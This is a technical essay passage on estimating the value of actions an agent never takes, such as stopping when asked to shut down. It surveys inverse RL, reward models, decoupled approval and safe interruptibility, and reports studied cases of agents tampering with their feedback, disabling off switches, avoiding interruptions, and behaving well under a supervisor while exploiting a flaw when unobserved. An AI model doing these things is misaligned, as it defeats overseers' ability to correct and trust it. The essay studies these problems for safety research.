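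Using the agent's own log as demonstrations would be misleading. The agent always continues, so if we assumed it was an expert, we would conclude that stopping scores at most 0.60. In the example, stopping would score 0.80.

### Not knowing where an action leads

In tasks with several steps, demonstrations also don't show what state an untaken action would have led to, so an analyst may be unable to tell whether a given reward function fits the expert's behavior.

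Suppose a reward function gives 0.2 for stopping, 0.5 for continuing, and 0.6 later if the database is undamaged. Stopping leaves the database undamaged, so it earns 0.8 in total. If continuing would damage the database, it earns only 0.5, and the expert was right to stop. If it would not, continuing earns 1.1, and the expert made a mistake. Without knowing which is true, the analyst can neither accept nor reject this reward function.

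Lazzati and colleagues handle this with two further sets. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit the expert's behavior wherever the unseen actions lead, and the *super-feasible set* contains those that fit it for at least one possibility of where those actions lead. The reward function above is in the super-feasible set but not the sub-feasible set. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter pair of sets can be learned from the same data.

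If all the data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives that action at least as much immediate reward as any other. This is because an unseen action with a higher immediate reward would be better than the expert's if both led to the same next state, and the data can't rule that out. Lazzati and colleagues call this result "a bitter lesson" because it makes inverse reinforcement learning little better than copying the expert.

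Only a little more data is needed to escape this. If the analyst knows where one untaken action leads, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, then the sub-feasible set includes rewards that favor the untaken action in the short term. This knowledge doesn't have to come from the expert, since unscored records of other people taking the action would be enough.

### Imperfect experts, random choices and changed conditions

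Less skilled people can add information because they do things that the expert doesn't. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start from a known formula for every feasible reward:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expert's expected total from state $s$ onwards, $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The last term, $\zeta(s,a)$, is the loss from taking $a$ instead of the expert's action. It is zero for actions the expert takes, and the demonstrations don't limit how large it can be for other actions.

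If a second worker always continues, and the operator knows that this worker scores at most 0.25 less per task than the expert, then stopping must score between 0.60 and 0.85, and switching gains at most 0.05. A second worker who always stopped would add no information. Poiani and colleagues show that, in general, demonstrations from an imperfect expert limit $\zeta$ only for actions that this expert takes and the best expert doesn't.

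In a one-step choice like this, the operator has to know most of the answer already to set the figure of 0.25. The method is more useful in long tasks, where one figure for a person's overall performance limits the losses from many separate actions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require a perfect expert. Each demonstrator has a limit on how far their total reward can fall short of the best possible total, and the method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their own limit, on actions that no earlier demonstrator took.

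The first test used a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Error was the gap, under the learned reward, between the value of the truly best policy and the maximum value. It fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20, while the error of a standard method called maximum entropy stayed at about 0.55. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained on their examples ranked the correct use of tools above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when trained on a single demonstrator's examples.

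Both tests had their best results when at least one demonstrator had shown the right choice for each portal or tool. Kim and colleagues suggest an optional penalty on rewards that make untaken actions look optimal. The penalty helps to pick a single reward from the set, but it assumes that untaken actions are worse without providing evidence for this.

An expert who chooses partly at random reveals much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider someone who earns a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$, on top of the ordinary reward. This person takes every action with some probability, and the probabilities reveal the differences in value:

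$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

If a worker stops in response to 90 percent of requests and $\lambda = 0.1$, stopping is worth 0.22 more than continuing. If the worker continues less than once in 1,000 requests, the difference is at least 0.69, but the data put no upper limit on it.

The values $Q$ still combine the immediate reward with everything that follows, so the reward is not yet identified. Cao and colleagues show that one number per state remains undetermined. Watching people with the same reward act under two sufficiently different sets of conditions determines the reward up to a constant that affects no decision. The conditions can differ in where actions lead or in how much people discount the future.

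Changing the conditions also helps estimate how much more a person who never randomizes values one action than another. If a worker stops when continuing would earn a bonus of 0.15, but continues when the bonus is 0.25, then stopping must be worth between 0.15 and 0.25 more than continuing without a bonus.

The formula infers an action's value from how likely the person is to choose it, which is valid only if the person chooses in the assumed way. A trained language model also gives every reply some probability, but applying the formula to those probabilities can give badly wrong values. For an agent that stops once in a million requests, the formula with $\lambda = 0.1$ implies that stopping is worth 1.38 less than continuing. This difference is larger than the whole scoring scale, and in the example stopping is actually worth 0.20 more than continuing.

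The model of how the chooser makes decisions can be wrong for people too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a constant rate, while psychological research suggests otherwise. A worker might also stop only because company rules require it, in which case the choice is evidence about the rules, not about the value of stopping.

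How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the operator wants to do. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticize the usual practice of treating one feasible reward as the true one. They instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss across all feasible rewards. In the shutdown example, the expert's demonstrations and the log show that the advantage of stopping is between 0 and 0.40. If the operator only has to choose between the two actions, stopping has a worst-case loss of zero. To estimate how much better stopping is, the operator should answer 0.20, which could be wrong by as much as 0.20.

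Lazzati and Metelli's method also accepts comparisons, in which a person states which of two courses of action is better. The person only needs a description of each, so a comparison can include an action that nobody has ever taken.

### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

Language model developers collect many such comparisons and train reward models on them. A reward model can score any answer, even one the policy never gives, but the score is an extrapolation if the answer is unlike any that people compared.

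Training makes this more likely, because the harder developers optimize the policy, the more its answers may differ from the ones people labeled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the answers of the policy trained with it.

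Optimization also favors answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that ten new kinds of answer are all worth 0.50, and that the reward model scores them with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.65 on average, and training will push the policy toward that kind of answer. A fixed reward model will keep giving it the same inflated score, whereas a learner that saw real outcomes would soon correct the overestimate.

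Recent measurements suggest that reward models generalize better to new policies than to new tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to tell successful runs of AI agents from failed ones. It scored the model by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. For agents not in the training data, the average AUROC was 0.795 after training on one other agent's runs and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for agents in the training data. On benchmarks not in the training data, the trained model did no better than an untrained version, no matter how many agents' runs it was trained on.

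An action that no agent takes may be a harder test than a new agent. A new agent attempts the same tasks as the others and probably does many of the same things, but none of their runs would include the untaken action. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an older finding consistent with this, that one common type of reward model loses up to 7 percent in accuracy when it scores answers from a different policy.

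A good reward model can stop being useful partway through training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that had received extra training with off-the-shelf ones by training a policy with each and rating the policies on a separate "gold" scale. When the judges used a "thinking" mode, the specially trained judge's policy peaked at 803 points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. When the judges gave only an answer, the specially trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout and peaked at 961, against 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's policy.

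An operator can't rely on a public benchmark to predict which reward model will work. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted reasonably well how much the policy would improve. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which has different prompts, was a much worse predictor and even correlated negatively with improvement.

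### Judging one action while taking another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback concerns the action the agent has just taken, but it can concern a different action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, though they were working on a different problem. They wanted to stop agents from tampering with their own feedback, for example by altering a recorded rating.

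They built on *approval-directed* agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. A supervisor rates how desirable an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected rating. The agent doesn't plan for future ratings, because each rating already accounts for the consequences the supervisor expects.

If the supervisor rates the action that the agent takes, the agent still gets more reward by tampering with the rating. Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the recorded rating. The agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

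*Decoupled approval* changes the procedure as follows:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy, and separately draws a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy.
2. The agent takes action $a$.
3. The supervisor rates $k$, and the agent receives a rating $\tilde d$ that the effects of $a$ may have corrupted.
4. Training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

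If the agent works half the time and presses the button the other half, the button now inflates the ratings of both actions equally. Queries about working receive an average rating of $1 + 5 = 6$ and queries about pressing receive $0 + 5 = 5$, so working is still rated 1 higher.

The general proof is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's honest rating and $c$ the amount that tampering adds, which depends on the action taken but not on the query. Since the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the expected update (leaving out $\alpha$) is

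$$E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + E[c]\;E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last factor, $\sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, is the gradient of a sum of probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and tampering does not affect the expected update. The proof fails if an action can inflate ratings specifically for queries about itself. Uesato and colleagues consider this kind of inflation likely in many real settings.

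They tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples and can move the blocks that store its feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The ratings in this experiment came from a neural network that had already learned the game from the true rewards, not from humans.

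Decoupling lets a supervisor rate an action without the agent taking it, but the basic version still misses actions the agent never takes. It draws queries from the agent's own policy, so if the agent stops once in a million requests, only one query in a million is about stopping.

The second algorithm of Uesato and colleagues avoids this by exploring more in its queries than in its actions. It keeps an estimated rating for each action and normally picks the highest, but sometimes picks at random. On the $M$th visit to a state, the probability of a random pick is $1/M$ for the action taken. For the query it is

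$$\max\big(1/M,\; \alpha_{\text{init}}\,|A|\big),$$

where $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a fixed step size and $|A|$ the number of actions. Random actions therefore die out, while random queries continue at a constant rate.

With two actions and $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.01$, an agent whose estimates favor continuing would stop about four times in its first 2,000 shutdown requests and ask about stopping roughly 22 times. Over the next 10,000, it would stop about once more and ask roughly 100 more times. The updates use only the ratings of queries, so a developer could turn off the random actions.

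The same change helps the policy-gradient version less. If the queries come from a different distribution $\mu$, each update must be weighted by $\pi(k\mid s)/\mu(k\mid s)$ to keep the protection against tampering. This leaves the expected update unchanged, so it still raises the probability of a rare, highly rated action only very slightly. Storing a rating for each action avoids this problem because the agent can switch as soon as the rating for stopping is higher.

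### Judging imagined behavior

A supervisor who rates a query has to work out what the action would lead to. ReQueST, a slightly earlier method described in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), uses a model to predict this instead. It trains a reward model before the agent acts in the real environment. It first trains a *dynamics model* on existing data, such as random movements or safe demonstrations, to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then uses this model to generate imaginary sequences of behavior, and a person rates each step.

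ReQueST searches for four kinds of sequence:

- sequences on which several reward models disagree, since a person's rating is most informative there
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which can expose actions that the reward model overrates
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which are likely to include unsafe states
- sequences that are as unlike earlier ones as possible

The second kind addresses the problem of inflated scores directly, because a person can correct an overestimate before any agent acts on it.

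In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in a square while avoiding a trap. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Methods that learned from real behavior in training found the goal quickly but never learned about the trap, and they crashed in roughly 70 to 90 percent of tests. With enough ratings, the ReQueST agent almost never crashed and reached the goal in about 60 to 80 percent of tests. In a car-racing game, the ReQueST agent's reward peaked near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000. Simulated users supplied the ratings in both experiments.

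These results depend on a dynamics model that is accurate for behavior outside its training data. That is reasonable to expect in the square, where the agent moves the same way near the trap as everywhere else, but less so for an agent that has never stopped in the middle of a database migration. If no record shows what state that leaves the database in, the model's prediction is a guess, and the person rates a predicted result that may be wrong. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that good dynamics models are hard to obtain in complex environments.

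### How far a judge can foresee the consequences

Approval has the corresponding weakness that the supervisor can be wrong about what an action would lead to. If judges give stopping an average rating of $j$, and the operator uses this in place of the missing mean score $m$, the estimated value of the stopping policy is off by

$$0.2\,(j - m).$$

Stopping would actually score 0.80 and continuing scored 0.60, so the operator would still choose correctly if the judges underrated stopping by less than 0.20. More judges would average out individual errors but not a shared one. The mean of a hundred independent ratings with a standard deviation of 0.20 has a standard error of only 0.02, but if every judge has forgotten that an interrupted migration leaves the database locked, the mean still contains that error.

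Some aspects of an untaken action are much easier to judge than others. When a model always refuses a certain kind of question, a specialist can read an answer written by someone else and check whether it is correct without predicting its effects. Judging whether the answer would help somebody cause harm is harder, because that depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Stopping a task falls between the two. The opinion of an engineer who has interrupted many migrations elsewhere can add information, because the engineer has seen outcomes that the operator's log lacks. Without that experience, the engineer is extrapolating, much as a fitted model would. Uesato and colleagues assume in their proofs that the supervisor's ratings are accurate. They warn that decoupling makes accurate ratings harder to give, because the supervisor never sees what the rated action leads to, and suggest that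 AI systems could help, for example by debating the action's merits.

Since then, language models have taken over much of the judging. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, list several recent examples, including DeepSeek-V4, whose developers use the policy itself as the judge, and Kimi K3, whose judge writes its own grading criteria and ranks answers in a tournament. They found no mention in the reports on these systems of whether the judge's scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct.

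An operator can check the judges' calibration on actions whose outcomes are known. In the shutdown example, judges could forecast the scores of the 2,000 tasks in which the agent continued. If they predicted 0.75 on average, they would be too optimistic by 0.15, since the actual average was 0.60. The operator could then correct the judges' forecasts for continuing, but their error for stopping might be different.

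Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how well such a correction carries over to another model's answers. Their judge, built by the company FuturixAI, estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They adjusted its estimates using 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. Although the judge was not given the correct answers, training with it worked about as well as training with an answer key. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2 percent to 76.8 percent with the judge and 76.9 percent with the key. During training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual rates of correct answers by 0.074 on average, about half the error of a more conventional judge built on the same language model.

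The adjustment worked less well where correct answers were rare. On 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28 percent probability of being correct, but only 17 percent were. Agnihotri and Kapoor could detect this overconfidence because they had the correct answers. To check the judges' ratings of stopping in the same way, the operator would need some tasks in which the agent stopped.

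## Exploring on purpose: what it buys and what it costs

The most direct way to learn what happens when the agent stops is to make it stop in a few randomly chosen tasks. With entropy bonuses and instructions to explore, which failed in the text gridworld, the model determines which behavior varies. An operator who cares about one choice can randomize that choice instead, for example with software that halts the agent after 1 percent of shutdown requests, regardless of what the agent would have done.

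### Twenty stops

In the running example, 1 percent of the 2,000 requests gives 20 stops. Every request has the same chance of selection, so the 20 tasks are a random sample of the 2,000, and their mean score is an unbiased estimate of the missing value $m$. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the 95 percent margin on the value of the policy that stops when asked is at most about

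$$0.2 \times 1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.044$$

in either direction. The worst-case bounds, 0.60 to 0.80, leave a margin of 0.10 around their midpoint.

| Share of requests with a forced stop | Stops | Margin on the mean score for stopping | Margin on the policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worst-case bounds) | 0 | ±0.50 | ±0.100 |
| 1% | 20 | ±0.22 | ±0.044 |
| 5% | 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.020 |
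| 10% | 200 | ±0.07 | ±0.014 |
| 50% | 1,000 | ±0.03 | ±0.006 |

The first 20 stops more than halve the margin, and halving it again takes about 60 more. The usual formula is only approximate for such a small sample. Hoeffding's inequality holds for samples of any size and gives a margin of 0.061 for 20 stops. Even by that stricter measure, eight stops are enough to improve on the worst-case bounds.

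Deciding whether to switch can take more data than that. The true score for stopping is 0.20 higher than for continuing, but with 20 stops we can measure it only to within 0.22, so we could easily remain unsure which action is better. About 50 stops would give at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The operator also has to make sure that the forced stop is the same action whose value they want to learn. Killing a process halfway through a database migration only shows the effect of an abrupt stop. An agent that finishes the current step and closes its files before stopping might score quite differently.

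The experiment's total loss is the number of trials times the average loss per trial. If stopping scored 0.40, the 20 trials would lose $20 \times 0.20 = 4$ points, out of about 7,200 for the whole log. Even if every stop scored 0, they would lose only 12. In fact stopping scores 0.80, so the trials gain 4 points, and switching permanently would gain 400 points in every further 10,000 tasks.

### Trials that cannot be undone

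This multiplication assumes that a trial does no damage after it ends. Suppose instead that one stop in 100 corrupts a database that all later tasks depend on. Twenty stops then have an 18 percent chance of corrupting it, and the loss grows with the number of tasks still to come. The trials might also fail to reveal the risk. Even if one stop in ten corrupted the database, all 20 would go well about one time in eight.

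*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone periodically resets it. Some theoretical work uses a more lenient standard, comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that has entered Hell meets this standard because no action there is better than any other.

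Even the lenient standard turns out to be dangerous to aim for. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1, never restarts, and might be in any environment that a computer could simulate. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

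$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value does not approach 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

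If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary capacity before it became unable to harm itself.

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action $n$ times and then never again, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
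2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the next try, and then gives maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate it, and everything the agent has seen fits it equally well.
3. In the second environment, one more try would be worth 1. The agent never makes it, and its own value stays below 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent with the guarantee must therefore keep trying everything, infinitely often.
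4. Each try of a destructive course of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the chance of surviving $k$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 37 percent after 1,000 tries and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000.

The theorem gives no timescale for any of this, and it applies only to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal everywhere. Today's language models have no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will be destroyed. It does imply that, in a dangerous world, a developer can't build an agent that has this guarantee and also stays both intact and capable.

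An agent that simply maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs can escape the theorem by giving up exploration. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with even odds that the date never comes. Trying the second action at the first step is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103, and further tries are no longer worth the lost reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, though it means the agent would never discover a reward that began at step 200.

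### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee keeps a probability for each possible environment and each possible policy of the mentor. At each step it may let the mentor choose the action, and it is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from the result. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs.

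Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably falls to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep learning large amounts forever. The proofs assume that the possibilities Mentee considers include the true environment and the mentor's real policy, and that how far ahead it looks stays bounded.

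The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must avoid whatever the operator fears. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in about 7 percent of steps.

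Only the exploration is safe, however. Mentee can still generalize badly and destroy itself with an action it wrongly believes is good. And if the mentor never takes some action, watching the mentor doesn't reveal that action's value. According to Plaut and colleagues, an earlier method by Kosoy can reach the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, which is the positivity condition applied to the mentor.

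A mentor's caution also makes the data less representative. If an engineer takes control for 1 percent of the shutdown requests and stops only the tasks that look safe to interrupt, the scores for stopping describe only those tasks, just as a bank's repayment records describe only the borrowers it chose. Stopping at random gives scores that represent all 2,000 tasks, including those the engineer would have refused to stop.

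The operator can combine the two by having the engineer rule out the 200 most dangerous tasks and then having software pick 20 of the other 1,800 at random. The sampling margin on the policy's value is then about 0.039, and worst-case bounds on the excluded tasks add 0.010, for a total of 0.049, about half the original 0.10. The operator still needs a limit on how badly the excluded tasks could go, and relies on the engineer to exclude the right ones.

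Mentee decides when to defer by calculating how much it expects to learn, which is impractical in complicated environments. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a simpler rule, under which the agent asks the mentor whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already recommended the action the agent would take. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and chooses the safe action separately in each, so advice about one region doesn't help in the others.

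Under two assumptions, however, the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of questions both go to zero. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. The second is that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, with the loss at most a constant times the distance between the situations. The second assumption is close to the Lipschitz condition used for bounds, and an operator would have just as much trouble verifying it.

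The later work by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their bound for avoiding catastrophe shows how slowly an agent might become independent. Over $T$ steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

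### Lending to applicants whom the model rejects

A lender's loss on any one loan is limited, so lenders can more easily afford random trials. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) studies what happens without them. It uses *censoring* to mean that a system rejects some group of applicants for as long as it operates, so no outcomes from that group ever enter its training data. This can begin with an unrepresentative first dataset, noisier records for some applicants, a stricter approval threshold or a change in the population. Retraining doesn't help, because each new model learns only from applicants whom earlier models approved.

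The usual accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. In one simulation, the model's AUROC was 0.80 among applicants with known outcomes but only 0.68 in the whole population.

The simulations created censoring by removing every good borrower in one group from the initial training data. They then compared several safeguards. One approved a random 1 percent of the applicants the model rejected. A weighted version also approved 1 percent, but favored those with the lowest predicted chance of repaying. Under a third, called *recourse*, rejected applicants learned what they would have to change to be approved.

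When the recorded features did affect repayment, the system approved nobody in the censored group if it had no safeguard. It approved 21.3 percent with weighted random trials, 41.6 percent with recourse and 53.0 percent with recourse plus uniform random trials. A system without censoring approved 58.6 percent. So few random approvals can have a large effect because the model retrains on the new outcomes and then starts approving similar applicants itself.

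Small groups can take a long time to show up in random trials. If a lender approves one rejected applicant at random in each period, and the group makes up 1 percent of those rejected, the lender will take 100 periods on average to approve a member of the group. Weighting the trials toward low scores can speed this up, but it concentrates the risk on applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repaying.

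Borrowers bear part of that risk, because a default may damage their credit record. A lender that counted only its own losses would therefore underestimate the harm from each trial. Random trials also treat identical applicants differently. That may be acceptable in lending, but the paper warns that in predicting reoffending it could violate the right to equal treatment under the US Constitution.

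Recourse gives applicants more control, but the new outcomes come from people who have already changed something, so they don't directly show how applicants would have repaid without the change. If a group can't make the required change, its outcomes stay missing. If the change improves the score without making repayment more likely, the lender approves more bad loans.

### When an operator overrides the agent

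Operators who interrupt an agent also generate data on what happens when it stops, though not from a random sample of tasks. If the agent learns from these interruptions, it may learn to avoid them.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If we ignore travel time, going outside then earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

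Whether it learns this depends on the training method. Two classic methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and after every step they move it toward a target. If the action earned $r$ and led to state $s'$, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose freely from then on. Sarsa uses the next action even when an operator forced it, so its estimates include the cost of future interruptions.

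Orseau and Armstrong show this effect in a small example with $\gamma = 0.5$. One route gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a state where an operator may force an action with reward 0. The other gives 0.9 per step and avoids that state. Without interruptions, the routes are worth 2 and 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the second, while Q-learning still learns to take the first.

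Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it ends up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning has this property, and so does Sarsa if it samples the next action from its own policy instead of using the forced one. Both still need enough uninterrupted exploration. If the operator always halts the agent in some state, the agent never observes the results of its other actions there.

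Their solution is to make the agent obey the button with a probability below 1 that rises slowly. For example, on the $n$th visit to a state, the agent might explore with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and obey the button with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt n$. If the operator presses the button on every visit and there are two actions, an action that the agent would otherwise never take still has a chance of at least

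$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

These chances add up to about five tries in the first 10,000 visits and about one more in the next 90,000, and the total grows without limit. If the probability of obeying rose faster, as $1 - 1/n$, the agent might get only about 1.3 tries however long it ran, and a wrong estimate could last forever.

The drawback is that the agent ignores one press in ten on the hundredth visit. An operator who needs every press to work could finish training first and then enforce all interruptions, but not if the agent has to keep learning while in use.

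In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any system that may replace the agent's chosen action with another. They tested four methods on two small grid puzzles. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

| Training method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
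|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action as executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Agents trained with methods that ignore forced actions leave the off switch alone, but they also fail to foresee the effects of the whisky. *Evolution strategies*, which compare whole policies by their total reward, take every override into account. In a third test, a supervisor aborted the real task if the agent exploited a flaw in a simulated version. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning agents tried to exploit it in both and were caught. Langlois and Everitt argue that this makes Q-learning the better choice despite its lower reward, because the supervisor can see the problem.

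These results don't settle how language models respond to interruptions. GRPO also ranks whole episodes by reward, so it may adapt to interruptions much as evolution strategies do, but neither study tested this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly over policies are easy to make safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt also point out that random exploration may not be enough when something can change the agent's actions. If a filter always replaces an action, the agent will never produce that action's outcome, however often it chooses it. A capable agent could also avoid experiences that would lead training to change its behavior. For both reasons, an operator should count the actions that were carried out rather than rely on the exploration rate in the training settings.

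Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but doesn't dare to when the rear car is too close. The rear car therefore learns to follow too closely, although its own passenger never intervenes. The paper shows that learners that see only their own actions can be misled in this way even in very simple games. It proposes discarding the experiences that interruptions have distorted, which requires each agent to receive a signal when another has been interrupted.

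## Cooperation and other cases where the outcome depends on the whole policy

In the example of the two self-driving cars, one car's outcomes depended on how a passenger in the other behaved. People and machines often respond to what an agent usually does as well as what it does at the moment, so trying an untaken action once may show little about the value of taking it regularly. Game theorists and decision theorists have studied such cases in detail.

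### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Consider an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the agent always defects, and its partner cooperates only if the agent cooperated in both of the previous two rounds. The partner therefore defects too, and the agent earns 1 a round. If the agent started cooperating, it would earn 0 for two rounds and 3 in every round after that.

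Nothing in the agent's experience suggests this. The agent may believe that the partner will defect whatever happens, and every round so far fits that belief. Against such a partner, always defecting would be the best strategy.

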